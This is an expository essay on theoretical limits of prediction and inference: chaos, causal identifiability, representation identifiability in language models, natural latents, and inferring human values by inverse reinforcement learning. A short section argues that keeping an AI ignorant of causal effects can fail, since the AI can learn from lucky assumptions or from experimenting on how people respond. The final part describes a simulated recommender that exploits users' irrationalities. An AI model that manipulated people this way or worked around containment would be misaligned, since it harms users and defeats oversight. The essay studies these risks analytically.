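Some predictions fail because no one can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases its argument on chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

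Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. AI Impacts, the research group that published the calculation, gives the disks a radius R of 2 cm and a separation L of 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk. It then hits a part of the surface that faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R, and the bounce doubles that angle. When the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least

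d × 2L/R = 5d.

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, has become 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk.

Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, and concludes that no intelligence could predict its path for more than 12 bounces. This overstates the quantum limit. The principle restricts how precisely position and speed can be known together, and for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second it would allow an initial error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and so about 22 bounces. Twelve is the limit for atomic precision, which is already far better than any pinball machine achieves. Both limits are low because making the initial error 1,000 times smaller adds only about four bounces.

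It is sometimes possible to control a system without being able to predict it. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps where its path is predictable, so they rarely need to foresee a dozen bounces. Each catch also lets them see again where the ball is. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies uncertainty at the atomic scale into unpredictable behaviour. A manipulator who could watch someone's reactions and adjust would also have much the same advantage as the pinball player.

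A different kind of limit would hold even with perfect measurements, no chaos and unlimited computing power. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, defines an inference device as anything in the universe that has a setup, which typically poses a question, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. Wolpert proves that no device can infer every quantity. If someone asks it "Will your answer to this question be no?", both possible answers are wrong. Two devices also can't both infer each other's conclusions if neither one's setup restricts the other's. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, had already used such results against Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intellect with complete knowledge of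 the present could predict the whole future. However, a second device may be able to predict the first one's answer to the question it can't answer correctly, and the theorem does not show that any ordinary question, such as who will win an election, is beyond an AI.

### Have human forecasters reached the limit?

Heninger and Wolpert give derivations, which others can check for errors and hidden assumptions. Other claimed limits on intelligence rest on judgement. For example, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that some tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

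AI forecasters have since caught up with the professionals. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer, too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the combined ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading a separate Metaculus competition that summer, as of August 20. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

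Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that the comparison is becoming less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection, though the company sells human forecasts. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market price for those questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that 442 forecasters had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it, so repeating the price would have been a strong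 strategy.

By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) described AI as equal to or better than the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Parity is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but we would also see it if AI were in the middle of improving past human level. The contests don't isolate geopolitics either, since the questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) also cover economics, sports and technology.

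In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander puts the chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people at about 70%. Daniel Reeves, who argues for a plateau, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues keep teams evenly matched, for instance with salary caps. His rough estimates of the room for improvement, one of which extrapolates from chess, suggest that when a market gives a 50% chance to an event that then happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%.

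An error that is "irreducible" for someone who reads the news may be reducible for someone with side information, such as private polls. Nobody has shown that everything an AI could observe before an election would be the same whatever the result. If AI scores level off, the cause might be randomness in world events or a weakness in how people train and use the models.

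## Which assumptions or experiments make a hidden answer recoverable?

A proof that two answers predict the same data depends on the details of both, and small changes to those details often invalidate it. Cause and effect is the standard example. Two quantities may rise and fall together because the first affects the second, because the second affects the first, or because something else affects both. In one simple case, no amount of passive observation can show which is true. A couple of dozen experiments would show it, and passive observation might too if the noise were of a different kind.

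### Seeing and setting

Suppose X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and affects Y by the rule

Y = 0.8X + noise,

where the noise follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.36. The variance of Y is then 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. Now reverse the model, so that Y comes first, with mean 0 and variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + noise of variance 0.36. The variances are again 1 and the covariance is again 0.8. When two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, their distribution depends only on their means, variances and covariance, so both models produce exactly the same data. In either model, an observer who sees that X is 1 should expect Y to be 0.8 on average.

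The two models predict different results when someone sets X to 1 rather than waiting to observe that value. In the first model, the mean of Y moves to 0.8. In the reversed model, it stays at 0, just as heating a thermometer with a match doesn't warm the room. If an experimenter sets X to 1 in 25 independent trials and concludes that X affects Y when the average of Y is above 0.5, the conclusion will be right about 99.4% of the time, whichever model is true. An observer who started with even odds and only watched would still give each model a 50% chance after a trillion observations.

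A hidden common cause could also produce the same data. If X and Y each equal 0.894 times an unseen variable Z of variance 1, plus their own independent noise of variance 0.2, the variances and covariance are the same as before. Setting X would not change Y in this model or in the reversed one, so telling them apart takes a second experiment that sets Y. In both experiments, setting one variable must not affect the other except through the causal link being tested.

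### What the shape of the noise can reveal

An observer can sometimes infer the direction of causation without experimenting. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) shows how to recover the whole causal structure from passive data, assuming that the relationships are linear, there are no hidden common causes, and the noise does not follow a bell curve. The method is for continuous data, but coin flips can illustrate the idea.

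Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability. The variances and covariance are the same as in the bell-curve case, but Y can now take only four values: 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. In the true direction, the leftover Y − 0.8X is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6 whatever X is. In the other direction, the leftover X − 0.8Y is 0.12 in size when Y is 1.4 or −1.4, and 0.84 in size when Y is 0.2 or −0.2. This leftover depends on Y, so it can't be independent noise, and the reversed linear model fails. With bell curves, the leftover is independent in both directions, so the data can't show which direction is true.

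Inferring the causal direction this way depends on assuming linearity. Suppose instead that Y takes one of the four values at random, and X is then 1 if Y is positive and −1 if it is negative. This produces exactly the same data as the linear model, but the causal direction is reversed and X has no noise. An observer who assumes linearity will infer that X affects Y in either case, and the data can neither confirm nor refute that conclusion.

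### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) generalises the point. It describes a system by a structural causal model, which has a rule for setting each observed variable from other variables and unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution for those factors. Such a model determines the answers to three layers of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers associations in passively collected data. Doing covers the results of interventions, such as giving everyone a drug. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died would have lived without the drug.

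The gap between the first two layers can be large. In one of their examples, recovery is 43 percentage points more common among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The figures differ this way because doctors were giving the drug to the patients it would help.

A second example shows that even experiments can leave a question open. In world 1, half of all patients recover with or without treatment and the other half die either way. In world 2, half recover only if treated and the other half recover only if untreated. In both worlds, a randomised trial of any size finds that 50% of each group recovers. The trial therefore can't establish whether the treatment killed a patient who took it and died. That patient would have died anyway in world 1 but would have recovered without treatment in world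 2. For a headache, a doctor could test the same person with the drug on one day and without it on another, but that answers the question only if the person responds the same way each time.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has probability 0 of being an exception, much as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being exactly ½. Exceptions exist between doing and imagining. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y copies X, experiments determine every counterfactual. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every model there is another that gives the same passive data but a different result for some intervention.

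An event of probability 0 in this sense need not be rare in practice, because engineers don't draw their designs at random. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem with a different mathematical definition of "negligible". They also note that a fully deterministic model with finitely many variables is always an exception. Much software is close to such a model. A programmer can answer a counterfactual question by restoring a program's saved state, changing one input and running it again.

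The limit applies at any level of intelligence. Bareinboim and colleagues note that an observer who can express only the questions of one layer cannot answer those of a higher layer, even with more computation or data. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models that group many detailed variables into a few coarse ones, so using a coarser description does not avoid the limit.

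Researchers can still infer causes from passive data, but the theorem shows that they need assumptions to do so. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions that are enough. For example, if researchers know which variables can affect which others, they can use a set of rules called the do-calculus to check whether passive data determine the effect of an intervention.

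### Bounds that need no assumptions

The earlier survey with 200 missing replies was a simple case of an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed from the late 1980s. For example, if an observer sees 70% of outcomes and 60% of those are successes, the overall success rate lies between 42%, if all the unseen outcomes are failures, and 72%, if they are all successes.

Estimating a treatment's effect involves more missing data than it seems, because nobody sees what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Suppose half of a group took a treatment and 60% of them recovered, while 40% of the untreated half recovered. The recovery rate for the whole group would have been between 30% and 80% if everyone had taken the treatment, and between 20% and 70% if nobody had. The treatment could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 40 percentage points or raise it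 by as much as 60. For a yes-or-no outcome, these bounds on the effect are always 100 points apart and include zero, so they never show whether a treatment helps.

Assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If the treatment never harms anyone, the effect is between 0 and 60 points. If chance alone decided who took it, the effect is 20 points. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. Manski calls this tradeoff the law of decreasing credibility.

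Experiments can also bound answers that they don't settle. In any randomised trial, the share of patients who recover only if treated is at least the recovery rate with treatment minus the recovery rate without it. It is at most the recovery rate with treatment or the death rate without it, whichever is smaller. In the trial that could not distinguish the two worlds, the share is therefore between 0%, as in world 1, and 50%, as in world 2.

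### Separating mixed signals

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to recover the hidden factors behind recordings and images. Suppose two microphones each record a different weighted sum of two people's voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to separate the recordings into two statistically independent signals. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that this method fails on bell-curve signals for much the same reason that the direction of an effect can't be recovered from them. If A and B are independent bell curves of equal variance, then so are (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, so independence can't be used to tell which pair is the original. With other kinds of signal, the voices can be recovered, except for their order and volume.

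If the mixing can follow any smooth rule rather than a weighted sum, assuming that the hidden factors are independent is nearly useless for recovering them. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proved that infinitely many solutions then exist. For example, each person's weight can be replaced with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine the original weight, so height counts as an independent hidden factor. Swapping the roles of height and weight makes weight count as one too. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since any measured variable would qualify.

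*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) examines "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate corresponds to one real factor, such as an object's size or colour. It proves that learning them from unlabelled examples is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. In the paper's experiments, the methods achieved the statistical properties their designers had aimed for, but the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

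A little more information restores identifiability. One approach adds an auxiliary variable, such as the time of a recording or the class of an image, that changes how the hidden factors vary but not how they mix. The same unmixing rule must produce independent signals for every value of that variable. If the auxiliary variable were age, the percentile trick would usually fail this test, because percentiles from a table for the whole population would not be independent of height among ten-year-olds. The proofs require the factors' distributions to vary enough across values of the auxiliary variable. Other methods use how signals change over time, a second view of the same object, or interventions on the factors.

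### Language models with the same loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that two models can have the same loss on unlimited test data and still behave differently on inputs that the data never contains.

They trained small models on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training data, and the loss does not depend on how a model completes it. The researchers tested how often the models still made the numbers match on rule-breaking prompts. They gave some models extra training on strings that broke the second rule, with completions that either made the numbers match or did not.

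| Extra training | Loss | Completions with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0215 | 44% |
| Completions that don't match | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Completions that match | 0.0199 | 83% |

Even without extra training, the result ranged from 34% to 63% across runs that differed only in their random starting point. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 44% average to inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and training method to favour some solutions over others. These biases act like a prior over models that fit the data equally well.

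Real text is more varied, and few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but a low probability has nearly the same effect. In a simplified setting, the paper starts with a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt. It then constructs a second model that can't learn the task from long lists of examples, though its loss is as close to the first model's as one likes. The two models differ only on prompts containing such lists. Each added example makes these prompts rarer, so with enough examples the difference hardly affects the loss.

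Anyone who can query the models and knows to try the prompt abaa can easily resolve this ambiguity, because one run shows how a model completes it. But a low loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about how a model behaves in situations that the text rarely covers.

Researchers have asked the same question about a model's internal representations. Many language models turn an input x into a list of numbers f(x), give each possible next token y its own list g(y), and score the token by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, written f(x)·g(y). These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities:

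log [P(y given x) / P(z given x)] = f(x)·[g(y) − g(z)]

If two models of this kind always give the same probabilities, the right-hand side is the same in both for every x, y and z. When the inputs and tokens are varied enough to use every dimension of the representation, this equality determines f up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. No one can tell from the outputs which transformation a model uses, because a change in g can always cancel it.

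Separately trained models never match exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that a near match may not be enough to make their representations similar. It constructs pairs of models whose expected losses are almost identical, but whose representations no linear transformation can bring close together. This can happen because lowering a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a quadrillion hardly changes the expected loss but moves the token's logit by about 14. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that similar logits guarantee similar representations. It also proves that the squared difference in logits is at most the difference in loss multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. With a vocabulary of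 100,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00001 and the factor is at least 53 million, so this bound is of no practical use.

Student models trained to match a teacher's logits preserved the teacher's internal concepts much better than students trained to match its probabilities in the usual way.

Two other papers go beyond the final layer, but they need further assumptions. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) covers earlier layers, provided that the rest of the network doesn't stretch or compress distances too much. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) shows that two models with similar logits must give each earlier token a similar influence on the output. It assumes that this influence varies smoothly and fades with distance, and that the next token depends strongly enough on the one just before it.

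### When two observers must share a concept

Linear transformations relate two networks of the same type. A person and an AI may have little in common internally, so it is harder to say when their concepts must translate into each other. This matters both for interpreting an AI's internals and for specifying what people want it to do. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee translation.

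They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that neither observes directly. Each latent must be a mediator, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice's latent is natural if it is also redundant, meaning that either part alone determines it. For two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. A measurement of either region reveals it, and once it is known, the detailed motions in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

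The theorem states that Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part is easy to prove in the exact case. Fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so it is then independent of itself and must be constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each is trivially a mediator. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either one alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

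The theorem still applies when the two conditions fail slightly. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then infer the majority Carol noted with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

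The theorem is less robust when the agents' predictions differ. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by the same researchers, gives a counterexample. One agent is almost certain that a channel copies a million random bits perfectly, and the other is almost certain that the channel's output is independent of its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert either agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains all million bits, and the second's contains none. One commenter replied that these two agents have very different beliefs, and that human experience and an AI's training data probably don't differ in this way. That may be right, but the exact theorem requires identical predictions, and an AI much more capable than people will often make better predictions than they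 do.

Natural latents also don't always exist. People care about many things that no two separate observations would each reveal, such as whether a friend's apology was sincere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such concepts can be translated, though a translation may still exist.

### What this means for keeping an AI ignorant

Scientists have to justify an assumption before others accept their conclusions, but an AI can benefit from any assumption that happens to be true. In the coin-flip example, an AI that always assumes linearity would infer the right direction whenever the world is linear, even if it had no reason to assume this. A safety claim that relies on the AI not knowing the direction must therefore allow for lucky assumptions as well as justified ones.

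An AI can learn from experiments that others have run. A model trained only on text learns passively, but the text includes reports of randomised trials and engineering tests, which contain information about interventions. Once deployed, the model may be able to run its own experiments by varying what it writes and observing how people respond. Keeping it ignorant of an effect would therefore require controlling both what it reads and what it can do.

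Even the question about the patient who died could be answered with measurements that the example doesn't include. If researchers found a gene that determined how patients respond, they could run the trial separately for each version of it. A stored blood sample would show which version the patient had, and the trial results for that version would show whether the patient would have lived without the treatment.

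## Can human values be inferred from human behaviour?

One proposal for aligning an AI with people is to have it infer what they want from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for a policy that achieves a high total. IRL works in reverse, using examples of a policy's actions to search for the reward function that explains them.

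The method can be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But travellers mostly know where they want to go and choose sensible ways of getting there, and the model relies on this. Without such an assumption, behaviour is compatible with any values.

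### What a rational agent's choices leave open

Some ambiguity remains even if the agent is perfectly rational. Someone who values cake at 2 and salad at 1 makes the same choices as someone who values them at 20 and 10, or at 102 and 101. Observing choices can't show which numbers are right. This doesn't matter if an AI serves only one person, but an AI dividing things between two people would need to determine whose gain is larger.

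An agent's choices may also not show which part of a plan it enjoys. Suppose someone walks to a park when they could take a bus to a cinema. They may value being in the park at 4 and the film at 3, and not care how they travel. Or they may value the walk at 4, being in the park at 0, and the film at 3. Both accounts give the park trip a total of 4 and the cinema trip a total of 3, so they predict the same choice.

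This is an example of potential-based shaping. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state of the world, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is 4 for the park and 0 elsewhere, which moves 4 units of reward from the park to the journey there. Over a whole plan, the Φ that one step adds cancels the Φ that the next step subtracts, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. The total reward of every plan from the same start changes by the same amount, so the best plan is still the best.

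*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that, for a noisily rational agent in one known environment, behaviour determines the reward for each state and action only up to shaping, however rich the data. Counting shows why. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the reward function has 30 numbers, but the agent's choice probabilities supply only 20 independent ones, because the three probabilities for each state must add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers correspond to Φ, which has one value per state.

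A second environment can help. If the walk now leads to the cinema and the bus to the park, someone who likes the park will take the bus, and someone who likes walking will walk. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

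If the reward may also depend on where the action leads, some shaping leaves the person's choices unchanged in every environment. The person might get a reward of 4 from arriving at the park by any route and nothing from being there. They would make the same choices as someone who enjoys being there, wherever the walk and the bus go. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended use. An AI that only has to plan the person's day could use either account of their reward.

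They also describe an ambiguity that does depend on the environment. Someone facing a 50% chance of each of two prizes might value them at 6 and 2 or at 4 and 4, since both pairs average 4. Offering the same prizes at different odds would distinguish between these two valuations.

### Beliefs and values in the same choice

So far the observer has known what the agent believes. Suppose the observer doesn't know this, and sees only that someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $10 if it stays dry. That person may think rain has a 50% chance and money is equally useful either way. Or they may think rain has a 25% chance and money is three times as useful when it rains, because they will need a taxi. The rain ticket is then worth ¼ × 3 and the dry ticket ¾ × 1, which are equal.

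Bets on the weather reveal only the product of probability and usefulness. Watching the person react to a forecast doesn't separate the two, because if the forecast doubles the odds of rain, the rain ticket becomes worth twice as much as the dry one on both accounts.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from a rational agent's choices, but those probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize has the same value in every state of the world. When a prize's value varies with the state, economists call this state-dependent utility.

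In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that gives every proposition both a probability and a desirability, instead of treating states and prizes separately. In this theory too, different numbers can fit the same preferences. For example, an agent might give success a 50% chance and a desirability of 1, and failure a 50% chance and a desirability of −1. Changing these to 75% and ⅔ for success, and 25% and −2 for failure, leaves the agent's whole ranking of propositions unchanged. The same preferences could therefore belong to someone who considers success and failure equally likely, or to an optimist who dreads failure. The probabilities are unique only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

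Researchers usually make an assumption about either people's beliefs or their preferences, and infer the other from behaviour. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real frequencies of events, and then infer preferences. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that instead assumed a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, and inferred what the servers believed about where to aim.

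### When the agent may be irrational

People also make mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know which actions are mistakes faces a much larger ambiguity. In the standard treatment, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into a policy π. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, so the ambiguity can't be due to limited data.

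The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner is compatible with both. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct, and the paper calls them degenerate. For someone who always picks cake over salad, the first three rows below are the degenerate pairs, and the fourth is an account a friend might give.

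| What the person wants | How they choose | What an AI serving that want would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | They take what they want most | Cake |
| To avoid cake | They take what they want least | Salad |
| Nothing | They take cake automatically | Either or neither |
| Good health | They give in to temptation | Salad |

A person who eats cake may well have wanted cake. But if we explain everything a person does by saying they wanted to do it, we have to conclude that they also wanted to miss trains and forget birthdays.

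Observing behaviour in a new environment helped with the walk to the park, but it doesn't help here, because the policy already specifies what the person would do in every situation, including what they would order after a doctor's warning. It also specifies what they would say, so "I should eat less cake" is one more piece of behaviour to explain. The second environment helped with the park only because the observer assumed that the person was rational in both.

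Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret to show how badly an AI could do if it had to act without knowing the reward. Regret is how far the AI's result falls short of the best possible one. Suppose that under some reward function the best policy scores 1, the worst scores −1, and the AI's policy scores x. Its regret is 1 − x, and the maximum regret is 2. If the true reward function is the negative of that one, the best policy still scores 1, but the AI's scores −x, so its regret is 1 + x. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Whatever the AI does, some reward function therefore gives it at least half the maximum regret.

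That proof is sound, but it covers the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is. An AI with a good prior over what people want could do much better on average.

### Why simplicity may not help

An observer could try choosing the simplest of the compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, though they prove only part of this argument and conjecture the rest.

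The proved part starts from the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward. A program that contains this pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by defining a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. By the same reasoning, any pair (p, R) has a counterpart of similar length with the opposite reward, −R, and a planner that reverses the reward again, so the policy is the same. Both results assume a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Such languages are called reasonable, but which languages qualify is an open problem.

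The paper conjectures that any pair people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum length. It argues that such a pair must record the strength of every bias, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. This effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper adds that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one set of judgements takes information that the policy does not contain. It also notes that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behaviour, despite a very long search.

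These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but so is the policy. The reasonable pair might still be the shortest way to produce that policy, and the degenerate pairs would then be longer. If the difference were 100 bits, as in the example, Solomonoff's prior would favour the reasonable pair by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

The conjecture could also be true because the brain has no separate parts for wanting and planning. In that case, the shortest program for a person's behaviour would not have them either, and dividing the program into the two would make it longer.

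The result about opposite rewards does not need the conjecture. Which of the two pairs is shorter may depend on details such as whether the programming language has a built-in command for choosing the largest number or the smallest. Adding the assumption that people get what they want more often than chance would predict is enough to remove this ambiguity. But excluding the obvious bad pairs one at a time leaves others, such as one whose planner acts automatically in half of all situations and greedily in the rest. This mixture is also an objection to a proposal that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs either.

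Solomonoff induction does not solve the problem, because it guarantees only good predictions, and every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour. Physics has a similar ambiguity, since a "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens would fit all observations. This rarely matters for forecasting, but it matters here because an AI would act on the reward function it inferred.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

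Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. Many IRL systems already make one such assumption, called noisy rationality, which is that people choose better options more often and err at random. This works for many choices of route, but it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, an AI that assumed it would conclude that someone who loses their keys every week enjoys looking for them.

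People do seem able to infer each other's values. They constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to an AI, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Those assumptions may be the right ones to use if the aim is an AI whose idea of human values people would accept, though agreement doesn't prove them correct.

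Language makes people's judgements about choices much easier to collect. A model trained on a large amount of text can learn which choices people regret, excuse or call foolish. These judgements are themselves behaviour, so the model can learn to predict them without solving the problem of inferring values. The normative step is to treat them as evidence of what people really want, for instance by assuming that people are usually sincere and know their own minds. This assumption is short and there is a great deal of data to apply it to, which is a good reason to expect AI systems to understand human values fairly well in practice.

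Relying on people's judgements still leaves open whose judgements to use, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI could use the answer people gave before the argument, the one they gave after it, or the one they would give after a week's thought. Even if the data show all three answers, they don't determine which one should count.

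Brain data could help in a different way, because the theorem assumes that the observer sees only the policy. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She might want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, although her belief and her goal are reversed. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chance of winning is high or low.

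Interpreting the algorithm requires knowing what its parts represent. A program variable named "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and neurons have no names. Brain data add evidence about how a person chooses, but someone must still decide which brain activity counts as wanting and which as a bias.

### Is it safer for an AI to know people's values or their biases?

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, however powerful the AI is. An AI that knows only people's biases can exploit people without giving them anything back, whereas one that knows only their values has to offer them something they want in exchange for what it wants.

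They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Every video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre and story, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses. The chance of full viewing is

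exp(−D² − d²),

where D measures the mismatch between the video and the user's preferences, and d the mismatch with the user's weaknesses. Only preferences affect how much the user benefits. The benefit is 10 − 100D², with 0 standing for whatever else the user might have done with the time.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users. A recommender given full information about the user got full viewings about 77% of the time. One that started with no information began below 40% and improved as it learned. Recommenders given only the user's preferences or only the user's weaknesses fell in between and did equally well, because preferences and weaknesses enter the viewing formula in the same way. An aligned recommender, which always chose the video that best matched the user's preferences, got full viewings only about 46% of the time.

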